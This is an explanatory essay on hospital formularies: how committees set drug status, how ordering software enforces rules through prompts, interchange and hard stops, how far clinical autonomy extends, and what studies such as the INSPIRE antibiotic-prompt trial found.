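# Clinical autonomy and overrides in algorithmically enforced hospital formularies

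## Hospital formularies and the prescriber's freedom to depart from them

A hospital formulary is the list of drugs a hospital has approved for routine use, along with the rules attached to them. Prescribers encounter it mostly through the software they use to order drugs, which also applies the formulary's rules. Suppose a woman is admitted to hospital with pneumonia. For years she has taken levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in capsules because her hormone levels never stabilized on tablets. When the admitting physician orders the capsule, the software rejects the order and offers the tablet, with a request form for anything else.

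The patient is hypothetical, but the formulary is that of the hospital company HCA Healthcare. *The Pharmacologic Clock Is Ticking* (Markos, Perkins and Graden, 2025), a training session on the company's formulary changes, includes its review of thyroid drugs. The formulary lists levothyroxine tablets in twelve strengths but no capsules. It lists the injection only as a 100-microgram vial, and only for patients who cannot swallow or take drugs through a feeding tube, for myxedema coma (a life-threatening failure of thyroid function) and for the care of deceased organ donors. Whether the woman gets her capsule depends on who wrote the rule excluding capsules, how firmly the software enforces it and who can release the order.

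### Why hospitals keep a list

Formularies began as military drug lists during the Revolutionary War, according to the *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021), published by the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP). In 1965 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began requiring hospitals to have a formulary in order to be paid, and the body that accredits American hospitals began requiring a committee to run it. Most formularies then simply listed the drugs the pharmacy stocked. ASHP's current definition also includes medication policies, organisational guidelines and decision-support tools, so the prompts on a physician's screen are part of the formulary under that definition.

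The most obvious reason for a formulary is that hospitals cannot buy, stock and administer every drug on the market, as the American Medical Association (AMA, 2021) observed in a report by its Council on Medical Service. The report also noted that most hospital formularies carry one or two drugs in each therapeutic class. Safety is another reason. The safety considerations in the University of Toledo's *Formulary System* policy include a drug's proneness to error, its potential for abuse and the risk that staff will confuse its name or appearance with that of a drug already on the list. Familiarity also makes care safer, since a nurse who gives one drug of a class every day learns its doses and hazards. At UCSF Health (University of California, San Francisco), the *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* allows only formulary drugs in treatment protocols, in order sets (ready-made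 groups of orders) and in the automated cabinets on the wards. A formulary also saves money, because a hospital that buys less variety can buy on better terms and throws less away.

Safety can also justify departing from the formulary. Nebraska Medicine's *Non Formulary Medications* (2021) presents the formulary as a safety measure but allows for the rare patient for whom no listed drug is suitable, because an unlisted drug may be necessary for safety and continuity of care. The woman with the capsules could qualify. Moving her to a tablet that has already failed would help the hospital control its stock but would not help her thyroid.

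### How the committee decides

A hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee, made up of physicians, pharmacists and others, decides which drugs are on the formulary and under what conditions. The committee is usually part of the medical staff, the self-governing body of the hospital's physicians, and the medical staff's leaders give final approval to the committee's policies. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend that nurses, administrators and other prescribers also have votes, and that voting members declare their financial interests. UCSF Health's committee has 15 voting members and meets once a month for 85 minutes. Any clinician there may ask the committee to add a drug, but drug-company representatives may not.

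For a new drug, a pharmacist prepares a monograph, a written review of the evidence in a standard format. Randomised trials and meta-analyses carry the most weight, but the monograph can also include observational studies, expert opinion and the hospital's own data. The committee can then add the drug, reject it or add it with restrictions. It also reopens old decisions when new data arrive, periodically compares whole classes of drugs, and can expedite a review, for example when a new drug treats a disease that had no treatment. ASHP advises checking how clinicians are using a drug 6 to 12 months after it is added.

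Ciccarello and colleagues argue that no formulary process should rest on economics alone. When two drugs are equally effective and safe, they endorse choosing the cheaper one, provided the comparison includes the costs of administration, monitoring and any longer hospital stay. They offer much less guidance for cases where the more expensive drug works better. Committees seldom use formal cost-effectiveness analysis, because it is complex and needs strong data, and there is no standard for how much a given improvement is worth. They do call it unreasonable to recommend a worse drug simply to save money. This is professional advice on how committees should work, and it does not establish how often committees under budget pressure follow it.

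Changing a formulary takes longer than a hospital admission. HCA allows four weeks for comment on a proposed change and four months to put it into effect. A patient who needs an unlisted drug immediately therefore depends on an exception process. ASHP asks every formulary system to include one that gives timely access, because the listed drugs may not meet a particular patient's needs. Its guidelines suggest allowing exceptions when the patient is allergic to the formulary drug, when that drug has failed, or when no formulary drug treats the condition. The woman's history with tablets fits the second ground.

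### What a drug's status permits

Hospitals label their drugs differently, but most schemes have roughly the four levels below. The examples are those Markos and colleagues gave for HCA in 2025.

| Status | What the prescriber must do | Stock | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulary | Order it | Routine | Aspirin 81 mg |
| Restricted | Meet set criteria | May take 24 to 48 hours to obtain | Indomethacin suppository, an anti-inflammatory |
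| Nonformulary but obtainable | Meet set criteria and file a request | May take 24 to 48 hours to obtain | Omadacycline, an antibiotic |
| Unavailable in ordinary practice | Accept another drug or request an exception for the one patient | None | Andexanet alfa, which reverses certain anticoagulants |

Clinicians may use a restricted drug only for stated indications, by stated services or in stated units. ASHP's examples are chemotherapy that only oncologists may order and neuromuscular blockers, which paralyse the muscles and are confined to operating rooms and critical care. A nonformulary drug is not on the list, and a prescriber can get it only through an exception, if at all. "Unavailable" seldom means that a drug can never be obtained, and HCA accepts requests even for drugs in the bottom row. UCSF Health is stricter about some unlisted drugs, which no one may order or store without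 approval from the committee's chair or a designee.

Two details of the UCSF scheme matter when software applies it. First, a restricted drug used outside its criteria counts as nonformulary, so its status depends on the patient and the purpose as well as on the drug. Injected levothyroxine, for example, can be routine for a patient who cannot swallow but an exception for one who can. Second, a drug can be permitted without being in stock. UCSF has a category of drugs that need no justification but that the pharmacy buys only when someone orders them. Similarly, HCA's warehouse in Florida stocked one strength of levothyroxine, with a recorded use of 270 across four regional divisions, but declined another, with a recorded use of 65, although both were on the formulary. When a prescriber learns that the hospital "doesn't have" a drug, the reason may be a clinical judgement or only a purchasing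 decision.

### Interchange, stops and overrides

Often the pharmacy changes the order itself, so the prescriber does not have to request anything. In therapeutic interchange, the pharmacist replaces the ordered drug with a different drug of similar effect, under a rule approved in advance, and need not call the prescriber first. In its 2004 guidelines on therapeutic interchange, the American College of Clinical Pharmacy accepts this where prescribers know of the committee's policy, and does not insist on a notice for each switch. Under Floyd hospital's *Therapeutic Interchange* policy, orders affected by a new interchange go to the physician's inbox for signature for the first three months. After that, the pharmacist makes the change and leaves a note on the patient's medication record. A physician who objects writes "Dispense as Written".

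ASHP uses "therapeutic substitution" only for a swap that the prescriber has not authorised, which it calls illegal, but one hospital network's policy, *Therapeutic Substitution* (2023), uses the term for swaps approved by a committee. The practice is lawful only if it is authorised, and physicians in a hospital usually give that authorisation collectively, before any particular patient is involved. The opt-out is therefore important because it lets a physician withdraw this general consent for one patient. ASHP asks for a way to opt out, and the American Heart Association's *Drug Formulary Statement* (2018) supports a prescriber's power to override a substitution "without undue administrative burden". The woman's capsule falls outside ASHP's definitions, since interchange involves chemically different drugs and generic substitution requires the same dosage form. A hospital that wants its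 pharmacists to change capsules to tablets without asking the prescriber needs a specific rule allowing it.

Clinicians enter drug orders in the order-entry system, which also applies the formulary rules. When an order departs from the formulary, the system can raise an exception flag, a notice shown to the prescriber or passed to a reviewer. A soft stop is a warning that the prescriber can pass alone, with or without giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order entirely or until someone else releases it. An override is a clinician's decision to proceed with an order against the software's recommendation or rule. If the system had shown the physician a warning that the hospital prefers tablets and let her continue, that would have been a soft stop, and she could have overridden it in seconds. She met a hard stop instead and had to request approval for her order.

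Prescribers who request a formulary exception usually have to document their clinical rationale, either by picking a reason from a list or by writing one out. Escalation means passing a disputed or uncertain order to someone with more authority or expertise. An appeal is a request for someone else to reconsider after the first reviewer refuses.

### What clinical autonomy covers

Clinical autonomy is a clinician's freedom to use professional judgement in treating a patient, within accepted standards. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2008), a federation of national medical associations, gives the fullest professional statement of it in its *Declaration of Seoul*, amended in 2018. The WMA describes physicians as free to exercise their judgement "without undue or inappropriate influence by outside parties or individuals". The extent of this freedom depends on the meaning of "undue", which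 the declaration partly explains. The WMA states that professional rules, standards and the evidence base limit autonomy, that physicians must take account of available resources, and that ethics committees and other forms of peer review may place reasonable restrictions on what a physician does.

The physician in the example is free to judge that her patient needs the capsule, and she can expect the hospital to consider that judgement on its merits. She cannot require the hospital to stock capsules in case such a patient arrives, and she cannot invoke autonomy to order a drug when the evidence is against it.

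Other passages of the declaration are harder to reconcile with formularies. The WMA warns that rules from administrators and payers may put savings before health, and that decisions about resources are frequently opaque. It also holds that no member of the care team should interfere with the independence of the physician who bears ultimate responsibility. Taken literally, that would forbid a pharmacist to change an order. The usual response is to treat the formulary as the physicians' own rule, made by a committee of their peers and so closer to peer review than to outside interference. The declaration does not mention pharmacy and therapeutics committees, so this is an interpretation. It is fair where physicians sit on the committee, the committee's reasons are open to inspection, and a prescriber can reach the exception process in time to treat the patient. It is much weaker where an exception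 takes three days and the patient needs the drug tonight. The WMA represents physicians and has an interest in their independence. Its declaration is a statement of professional ethics and offers no data on whether patients do better when physicians have more independence.

### The insurer's formulary is a different instrument

Most public argument about algorithms that refuse treatment concerns insurers. An insurer's formulary determines which drugs the insurer will pay for and often how much the patient must contribute. *Formulary Management*, from the Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy (AMCP), describes the common design, in which drugs are placed in tiers. Insurers enforce their formularies mainly through prior authorisation, which requires the prescriber to obtain approval before the insurer will pay. The AMA's *Economics of Prescription Medication Prior Authorization* (2024) links this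 practice to opaque manufacturer rebates and drug pricing. A hospital's formulary determines what clinicians can order and the pharmacy will supply inside the building, and the people who write it work alongside the people it binds. In June 2026, AMA delegates voted to oppose AI as a substitute for physician review in insurers' coverage decisions. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) cites an AMA survey in which 61% of physicians feared that AI-driven prior authorisation was increasing denials and 75% reported that denials had risen over five years. These figures reflect physicians' impressions of insurers and do not measure how often hospital software blocks a justified order. The two systems can overlap, as at UCSF Health, where the pharmacy dispenses one class of formulary drugs only after confirming that someone will pay.

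### The rule, the software and the model

A prescriber who complains that "the computer refused" may be objecting to any of three things. The first is the rule itself, which the committee debated and voted on. For example, a physician who thinks HCA's criteria for injectable levothyroxine are too narrow can ask the committee to change them.

Staff have to translate the rule's text into screens and checks in the software, and they can make mistakes. The criteria allow the injection for patients who cannot take drugs by mouth or feeding tube. A program might ask the prescriber to confirm this, or it might block the injection when it finds no nil-by-mouth order in the chart. The second check could block an order that the rule allows, such as one for a patient who has been vomiting since morning. Software can also block orders before the committee has approved the change. Ciccarello and colleagues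 note that a drug shortage may demand urgent changes before the members can vote, and they list blocking orders in the electronic record among the tools for handling a shortage.

The third is a model that produces its own recommendation. The WMA's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) defines machine learning as improving algorithms at a task by finding patterns in data rather than following explicit, pre-programmed instructions. A model trained on past admissions might rank the tablet first for this woman. The committee may have approved the model, but it did not write the criterion that produced the ranking, and her physician may have no written criterion to dispute. The recommendation also invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

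The World Medical Association (WMA) asks that a physician review every AI output and have final authority over it before it affects care, and that clinicians be able to question and override AI recommendations. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary formulary blocks. The WMA broadly defines AI as systems for tasks that normally require human intelligence, which might include a simple rule-checker, but its definition of machine learning clearly does not. A hospital could therefore give physicians final authority over every model it runs and still use conventional code to block a drug order.

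## How formulary rules are built into ordering software, and where they constrain judgement

A software rule that blocks a drug order usually begins as a sentence in a committee's minutes. *Formulary Reconciliation* (Martino, Stevens and Park, 2024) describes a year spent tidying the formulary of UC San Diego Health, a system of four hospitals. One restriction it gives as an example limits tocilizumab, an antibody that dampens inflammation, to the haematology and oncology services for treating cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous inflammatory reaction to some cancer treatments. A pharmacist applying this rule can phone the ward to ask what the drug is for, but software has only the patient's record and whatever the prescriber types, so someone has to decide in advance which entries will satisfy the rule.

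### From the minutes to the order screen

Inconsistent wording makes formulary restrictions hard to translate into software. Martino and colleagues found the same kind of restriction described as "restricted to oncology", as "prescribing restricted to hematology/oncology/BMT attending physician" (BMT is bone marrow transplantation) and as "inpatient use is restricted to the oncology service only". The intent was the same each time, and an experienced pharmacist would probably guess it, but a programmer who took the words literally would write three different rules. The second would block orders from a junior doctor on the oncology ward, and the third would not apply to outpatients.

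The programmer then breaks the sentence into conditions. The drug condition has to specify the formulation. UC San Diego, for example, restricts long-acting tacrolimus, which prevents transplant rejection, to two services but leaves the immediate-release form unrestricted. The software can take the indication from the patient's list of diagnoses or make the prescriber pick a reason from a menu. "Service" might mean the prescriber's own department or the team responsible for the patient, and "inpatient" might or might not include someone waiting in the emergency department. A rule that depends on a laboratory value also needs a cut-off, a limit on how old the result can be and an instruction for patients who have no result.

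UC San Diego decided against enforcing its restrictions with alerts and extra questions on the order screen, partly because clinicians who see too many alerts stop heeding them. A hospital that did want to enforce the tocilizumab restriction could code it roughly like this:

```
WHEN a prescriber signs an inpatient order for tocilizumab:
    IF indication = "cytokine release syndrome"
       AND responsible_service IN ("haematology", "oncology"):
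        send the order to the pharmacy
    ELSE:
        refuse the order
        open the exception request form
```

Suppose a man with lymphoma develops the syndrome on the haematology ward, a few days after an infusion of engineered immune cells. His physician picks the indication from the menu, both conditions are met, and the order goes to the pharmacy. A woman on the same ward has the same cancer, treatment and reaction, but her blood pressure drops and she moves to intensive care, where the critical-care team takes over her care. Although she is sicker and her indication still matches, the software blocks her order because the service no longer does.

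The committee presumably wanted a cancer specialist involved in the decision, and one may well have been at her bedside. The programmer could fix the rule by also accepting patients whom haematology is seeing as a consultant. But that version would let through orders from any team with an open haematology consultation, including orders the haematologist had advised against. No version will sort every patient correctly, so the last two lines of the code matter a good deal. Ciccarello and colleagues ask hospitals that set criteria for a drug to have a process for patients who need it but do not meet them.

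*A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes one way to check orders against rules. When a physician submits an order, the order-entry system sends it to a separate rule engine, which returns any alerts. The physician then cancels the order or overrides the alerts. Pharmacists wrote the first rules in 2013 for 150 drugs, based on medication errors recorded since 2011. These were safety rules, but formulary rules can run the same way. *Establishment, maintenance and application effect analysis of the prescription pre-review system* describes another Chinese hospital, where engineers and pharmacists build the rules together and pharmacists lead the maintenance, so the people responsible for keeping the rules current understand the drugs.

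Testing finds some of the mistakes. *Development and evaluation of a computerised clinical decision support system* (Pruszydlo, Walk-Fritz and colleagues, 2012) describes a program built at Heidelberg University Hospital in Germany to convert patients' home drugs to formulary drugs. The team ran the first version on 1,176 drugs that pharmacists had already converted by hand, and found 25 suggestions that were inadequate or wrong. They removed four groups of drugs, including insulins, from automatic switching before testing again. However, testing can miss mistakes that don't affect the cases chosen. Tests of the tocilizumab rule would not reveal its fault if they included only patients who stayed on the haematology ward.

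Rules also go out of date. In UC San Diego's formulary, 880 entries, covering 377 drugs, carried conditions in free text, which staff had worded in 309 different ways. A review cut the number of wordings to 155. It also found a drug combination that had left the market but was still restricted to the infectious disease service, and several steroid creams marked as restricted although the committee had never evaluated them. At least one patient waited several hours for infliximab, needed for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, because a cautious reading of unclear text, rather than a coded block, led staff to seek approval for a use that the hospital considered appropriate.

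Martino and colleagues kept the restrictions in a single online formulary because they expected a second copy in the ordering software to become inconsistent with it. Larger networks may not be able to keep a single copy. Urbanski, Cello and colleagues (2022), in *Formulary management guiding principles for automated systems*, address organisations where several systems each need a record of the same drug, and call for controlled changes to keep the records consistent.

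### From a nudge to a refusal

Ordering software can favour a committee's preferred drug without blocking the alternatives. The mildest way is to list the preferred drug first. If the hospital prefers pantoprazole for stomach acid, the software can show it above esomeprazole in the search results. The prescriber sees both and can choose either, but the drug at the top has a slight advantage.

A default selection steers the prescriber a little more. An order set for pneumonia might open with one antibiotic already ticked, and the prescriber has to notice that her patient is different and untick it. If she doesn't, the patient may get the usual drug without anyone having decided that it was suitable. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend building treatment guidelines into order sets, and they advise that guidelines avoid nonformulary drugs. UCSF Health treats a change to an order set as a formulary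 decision if it affects the choice of drug. Under its *Formulary Extensions & Changes to Existing Formulary Medications*, the pharmacy and therapeutics committee votes on such a change, usually without a live presentation.

Ordering software can suggest an alternative after the prescriber has chosen a drug. At the University of North Carolina's medical centre, Maxwell, Amerine and colleagues (2021) studied a prompt that appears when a prescriber orders certain nonformulary drugs. It names the approved replacement with its strength, dose and frequency. The prescriber has to read the prompt but no longer has to look up the conversion.

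With automatic interchange, the replacement goes ahead unless someone objects, so the prescriber's freedom depends on noticing the change and knowing how to reverse it. Hospitals disagree about whether her prior consent to the policy is enough. *Generic Substitutions and Therapeutic Interchanges in Hospital Pharmacies* reports that, according to pharmacists in Saudi Arabia, health-ministry and private hospitals generally require a physician to approve each therapeutic interchange, while military hospitals do not.

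Leaving a drug out of the searchable list is an even firmer constraint, because it hides the option. UC San Diego omits nonformulary drugs from the preference lists that clinicians use for ordering. Clinicians can still obtain these drugs through an approved procedure, but a new resident who searches and finds nothing may conclude that the hospital cannot supply the drug. She gets no message to override, and if she places no order, the committee has no record that she wanted the drug.

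A refusal at least tells the prescriber that a rule exists and that she can contest it. The price is work and delay. At UC San Diego, inpatient use of a drug reserved for outpatients needs permission from an authorised pharmacist, a pharmacy manager or the committee's chair, and a nonformulary drug costing more than $5,000 needs a manager's approval as well. An hour's wait for a cholesterol drug does no harm, but the same hour could matter a great deal to the woman in intensive care. (Trials of hard stops, which test what such blocks do to patients, belong with the question of how firmly software should block an order.)

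### What happens to drugs from home

Patients arrive in hospital on drugs that someone else chose from a much wider range than the formulary, so formulary rules often affect established treatments at admission. German hospitals switch about half of their patients' previous drugs on admission, according to Pruszydlo and colleagues. In their pilot study of 30 patients, staff made 21% of 128 such switches incorrectly, mostly through errors in dose or in splitting combination products into single drugs.

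The Heidelberg program replaces that improvisation with a fixed sequence. It looks for the patient's own product on the formulary, then for another product with the same active ingredient, strength and form, and then for the same ingredient in a different strength, adjusting the dosing to fit. If those searches fail, it proposes a different drug of the same class, using conversion factors for 21 classes. For example, it converts 20 mg of simvastatin a day into 40 mg of pravastatin. It refers any drug it still can't match to a physician or pharmacist.

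In the final test, on 1,333 drugs, the program found a formulary drug in 91.6% of cases, and a senior pharmacist judged none of its suggestions wrong. The 91.6% somewhat overstates the program's ability to find substitutes, since 31.7% of the drugs were already on the formulary and needed no switch. Only 7% of the suggestions involved a different active ingredient. The program and the hospital's pharmacists disagreed about 386 drugs. The reviewer, who did not know the source of each suggestion, preferred the pharmacists' choice for 100 of these and the program's for about 60, and considered the rest equivalent. The test used records of past consultations, so it measured the accuracy of the conversions and not their effect on patients' health.

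In *A newly developed algorithm for switching outpatient medications*, Möller, Oetting and colleagues (2024) tried a similar procedure at a military hospital in Hamburg that also treats civilians. A pharmacist applied it to 475 drugs taken by 100 patients, most of them in urology. The most common obstacle was missing information about the drugs, with no product name for 23.9% and no strength for another 1.7%. Of the 338 drugs that went through the procedure, 88 were already on the formulary and 200 had a counterpart with the same active ingredient. The equivalence tables led to a different drug for only eight. For 39, no switch was possible and the pharmacist prepared a special order.

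In both German hospitals, most switches changed only the manufacturer. This matters for autonomy because a physician rarely has a clinical reason to prefer one company's amlodipine to another's. The contentious switches are those to a different drug. They are a small share of the total in Heidelberg and Hamburg but can be much more common in particular drug classes.

Wang, Fogerty and Horwitz (2017), in *Effect of therapeutic interchange on medication reconciliation during hospitalization and upon discharge*, studied six of those classes, including statins and drugs that suppress stomach acid. They reviewed the charts of 303 patients aged 65 or older who were admitted to Yale-New Haven Hospital in 2009 and 2010 with heart failure, pneumonia or acute coronary syndrome. Clinicians interchanged 244 of the patients' 555 drugs in these classes (44%). The dose or frequency appeared to be wrong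 in 78 of these interchanges (32%). At discharge, the researchers found suspected errors in 11.5% of the interchanged drugs and 4.2% of the others, a relative risk of 2.75 (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 5.19). The most common error was sending a patient home on a different drug of the same class for no clear reason.

These numbers are worrying, but they come from a poorly supported form of interchange. Yale's software warned prescribers that a drug was off the formulary but did not give the equivalent dose of the formulary drug. The reviewers also had to infer from charts whether a change was deliberate, and they did not examine whether any error harmed a patient. Nor can the formulary have forced every switch, because clinicians interchanged 146 statins when only 129 were nonformulary. Wang and colleagues report that at another academic medical centre, all but 15% of patients with an interchange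 restarted their original therapy.

North Carolina's prompts gave help that Yale's warnings did not. Maxwell and colleagues compared 737 interchanges from the six months before each drug class got prompts with 733 from the six months after. The share of admission interchanges that followed the approved protocol rose from 63.6% to 73.0%. The rate of omitted or duplicated drugs at discharge fell from 12.1% to 11.2%, a difference that chance could explain. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the prompts appeared only at admission. Kang and colleagues, whose earlier study Maxwell and colleagues summarise, saw discharge errors fall from 64.5% to 16.3% after introducing alerts that also covered discharge. But their interchange protocol was new, their starting error rate was far higher, and they looked at only three drug classes.

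Errors occur both when patients are switched to the formulary drug and when they are switched back, and software has so far handled the first step more convincingly than the second. These studies counted discrepancies in drug lists, so they do not show that interchange injures patients. Wang and colleagues note earlier work supporting the view that outcomes after a switch are usually equivalent.

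### Patients who do not fit

The Heidelberg program would probably switch the woman who takes levothyroxine capsules to a tablet, because it treats comparable forms of the same ingredient as interchangeable and does not use her years of unstable hormone levels as an input. Hamburg's procedure switches only within a dosage form, so it might have led to a special order for her capsules instead. The experts at both hospitals were careful, but they defined "the same drug" differently.

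Her history shows why failed treatment is harder to code than allergy. An allergy usually has its own field in the record that a rule can check, but a drug that did not work may be mentioned only in an old letter or remembered only by the patient. For 64 of the 100 patients in Hamburg, the interview was the main source of information about home drugs. Software that runs before the interview will treat the patient as new to the formulary drug. It can also miss an intolerance short of an allergy, such as nausea that made someone stop taking a tablet.

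When a patient has difficulty swallowing, a drug may be suitable but not in the form prescribed. Heidelberg's pharmacists sometimes improved on the program by considering a patient's age or mental state and avoiding a regimen that required splitting tablets. A formulary may also lack the liquid that a stroke patient needs. At UCSF, adding a liquid to a formulary that lists only the tablet requires a proposal and a committee vote, so the addition helps later patients more than the one who prompted it.

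When a patient is stable on a drug with little margin for error, the safest rule can be to forbid switching products. Hamburg's drug committee lists seven active ingredients for which staff must not switch products. Five are for epilepsy, and two, ciclosporin and tacrolimus, are for preventing transplant rejection. A senior physician signs a special order for these drugs. If a transplant patient who takes long-acting tacrolimus were admitted under the orthopaedic team with a broken hip, a literal coding of UC San Diego's restriction would block her usual product and leave the immediate-release form available, which is the sort of change Hamburg's committee wanted to prevent.

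Keeping patients on their home drugs makes sense only if those drugs are working. In Managed Care's *Automatic interchange at the hospital can disrupt medication therapy*, David Chen of ASHP points out that many patients enter hospital because their drugs are not working, and that changing them is the purpose of the stay. When a home drug is working, the hospital can sometimes avoid substitution by letting patients use their own supply. A Canadian pilot with 95 patients, *Evaluation of an Intensive Pharmacist Intervention in an Inpatient Therapeutic Interchange Program*, offered that option along with counselling about discharge drugs.

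A menu of indications may not cover rare diseases. UC San Diego generally approves a drug for its licensed uses and for others that recognised reference works accept, and a team that regularly wants to go beyond these must ask the committee. A patient with a rare disease may need a drug for a use that is neither licensed nor accepted by those works. If the order screen offers a closed list of reasons, the physician must abandon the order or choose a false reason. Checking the indication causes problems when the software treats an unfamiliar use as a wrong one, but it does prevent some bad substitutions. The Heidelberg program, for example, will not replace felodipine, a blood-pressure drug, with nimodipine, which belongs to the same class but is licensed for preventing spasm of the brain's arteries.

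### Consistency against discretion

Rigid rules have more merit than a frustrated prescriber is likely to admit. Two patients with the same illness should not receive different drugs because their physicians trained in different cities. A short formulary also keeps nurses working with drugs they know. Money saved on one drug can pay for something else, and Wang and colleagues cite hospitals whose annual savings from interchange ranged from less than $10,000 to more than $1 million.

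Ciccarello and colleagues describe an analysis in which a hospital accepts a somewhat worse outcome from a cheaper drug and spends the savings on something that benefits patients more overall. On that reasoning, a physician who wins an exception may be spending money that would have done more good for another patient. Antibiotic overuse harms others more directly, by breeding resistant bacteria. Exceptions can also be unfair if they depend on how long a physician is willing to argue as well as on the patient's need.

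Consistency is a persuasive reason to reduce unwarranted variation, but it does not determine which variation is unwarranted. Giving the capsule to a woman for whom tablets have failed is consistent with giving everyone else the tablet, because their clinical situations differ. A rule that ignores her history makes the product uniform by treating those situations as the same.

The evidence on safety is mixed. A short formulary reduces mistakes with unfamiliar drugs, but it also requires converting patients from one drug to another, and a third of those conversions at Yale looked wrong. Clinicians made those errors by hand, while Heidelberg's program made none in its final test. This is a reasonable argument for rigid rules over letting each physician improvise, but not over informed discretion. When Heidelberg's pharmacists and the program disagreed, the pharmacists made the better choice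 more often, because they could consider details about the patient that were unavailable to the program.

The savings are real but uneven. Wang and colleagues took their range from research published in 2002, and at the low end a hospital saves less than the price of some single treatments. Some of the cost may also shift to patients, who can leave hospital with a new prescription while they still have a bottle of the old drug at home. A hospital that defends a refusal by saying the savings could help other patients should be able to say roughly where the money went, because otherwise the same argument would justify almost any refusal.

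Prescribers do not always exercise discretion for clinical reasons. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI can make health system pharmacy faster, safer, smarter* (2026), Alan Portnoy, a clinical pharmacist at the drug-database company FDB, says that some physicians and patients simply insist on a particular product. Kevin Lu of the University of South Carolina attributes most departures from the formulary to time pressure, which makes it easy to miss a drug's status. Neither offers figures. If Lu is right, however, a good prompt would prevent most departures without blocking any orders, and the remaining departures would be more likely to have a reason.

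The case for firm rules is therefore strongest for switches between products with the same ingredient, strength and release, which made up most of the German switches and seldom involve clinical judgement. Even here, a committee can name exceptions in advance, as Hamburg did with its list of drugs that staff must not switch. For changes to a different drug, the evidence better supports having the software calculate the conversion and letting someone who knows the patient reject it quickly. A hospital would lose little by this if most prescribers accept sensible suggestions. North Carolina's figures support that assumption only modestly, since more than a quarter of interchanges still departed from the protocol after the prompts were introduced.

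### AI in preparing the committee's decisions

AI has begun to be used before any rule is written, to help prepare the monograph that the committee reads before it votes. Steve Pickette, chief clinical pharmacist at the drug-information company InpharmD, says in an AJMC interview (*Dr Steve Pickette*) that pharmacy residents used to need about six weeks to draft and correct a formulary review and that AI can do it in 20 seconds. This comparison overstates the time his company's product saves, because the six weeks include editing and checking, while the 20 seconds produce a draft that a drug-information specialist then has to verify.

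Pickette warns that published studies can be biased, that the AI sometimes gets data wrong, and that the causes of its errors can be hard to trace. He says his company never supplies AI output without a human specialist's assessment, but he gives no error rate for the drafts or the checked versions. He is also developing a tool that would estimate the cost of converting a hospital from one drug to another and whether the conversion would work for every indication. An interchange rule depends on that second answer, so a mistake in it could get past the committee and affect thousands of orders. Committee members are also susceptible to automation bias, especially if they read the draft but not the trials behind it.

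Portnoy argues that hospitals cannot write substitution prompts by hand for thousands of drugs, but that AI could identify formulary alternatives for all of them. Under the interchange protocols at Heidelberg and North Carolina, people approved each conversion beforehand. An alternative that AI finds on the spot has no such approval, so it can only be a suggestion until the prescriber accepts it. If the committee approved the tool as a whole and prescribers accepted nearly all its suggestions, the model would shape the hospital's drug use without anyone having voted on a particular substitution.

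That is still some distance from letting a model decide what is on the formulary. Neither Pickette nor Portnoy describes a hospital where a model sets a drug's status without a committee vote. Becker's Hospital Review quotes pharmacy leaders at Mount Sinai in New York, who had already launched an AI tool for insurers' prior authorisations and were considering AI for verifying orders and managing stock, but did not mention formulary status. Their proposals go through a pharmacy review, then wider committees of physicians, nurses and pharmacists. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that ASHP's policy also treats AI as an aid to pharmacy staff that needs human oversight and should not replace them.

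## Prediction models that steer drug choice for the individual patient

Prediction models have influenced individual drug orders more than formulary committees' decisions. Some of the best-tested models advise on antibiotics at the hospital company HCA. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) tested software that estimated a patient's risk of a drug-resistant infection and, if the risk was low, recommended a narrower antibiotic than the physician had ordered. The physician could order either drug, so any disagreement was about whether the patient was likely to need the broader one, not about formulary status.

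### The pneumonia trial

A physician treating pneumonia usually has to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the germ. A standard-spectrum drug such as ceftriaxone is enough for most patients, but it does not cover MRSA (methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*) or *Pseudomonas*, another bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. Vancomycin covers MRSA and cefepime covers *Pseudomonas*, but these extended-spectrum drugs encourage resistance and raise the risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that can follow antibiotic treatment. Gohil and colleagues cite estimates that about half of patients admitted with pneumonia receive extended-spectrum drugs unnecessarily, and they attribute much of this to physicians' fear of missing a resistant infection.

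The researchers built their models from the records of 199,903 pneumonia patients at 140 HCA hospitals. They used recursive partitioning, which sorts past patients into groups through a series of questions, such as whether a laboratory had ever found MRSA in the patient. A new patient's estimated risk is the share of past patients in the same group who had a resistant infection. The researchers considered more than 50 variables, including recent antibiotics and hospital stays, other illnesses, laboratory results on admission, and how often cultures at each hospital grew resistant bacteria.

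The software ran a check when a physician ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for pneumonia in a patient outside intensive care, within 72 hours of admission. It looked up the patient's risk of the infection relevant to the drug, such as MRSA for vancomycin or *Pseudomonas* for cefepime. If the risk was below 10%, the threshold an expert panel had recommended, a prompt advised standard treatment and offered to substitute ceftriaxone with one click. The prompt was a soft stop, meaning the physician could decline it and continue with the order.

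The INSPIRE trial randomly assigned 29 HCA hospitals to the prompts and 30 to their usual stewardship programmes, which aim to restrain antibiotic use. Gohil and colleagues compared how prescribing changed between an 18-month baseline and a 15-month trial period that ended in June 2020. Their main measure was days of therapy, counting each extended-spectrum antibiotic a patient received on each of the first three days, so two such drugs for three days made six days of therapy. The rate fell from 613.9 to 428.5 days of therapy per 1,000 patient days in the hospitals with prompts, and from 633.0 to 615.2 in the others. Relative to the change in the other hospitals, this was a 28.4% reduction (95% confidence interval 22.2% to 34.1%).

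The reduction did not visibly harm patients. In the hospitals with prompts, 6.7% of patients later moved to intensive care and 10.8% needed a switch to a broader antibiotic, compared with 6.9% and 11.9% in the other hospitals. Stays averaged 7.1 days with prompts and 6.8 days without, a difference that chance could explain. The analysis left out patients who went to intensive care within their first two days, and therefore some of those who deteriorated fastest. Adding back those who moved on the second day barely changed the results. Death was not one of the trial's three safety outcomes, but counting every death as a transfer to intensive care also gave nearly the same result.

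### What prescribers did with the prompt

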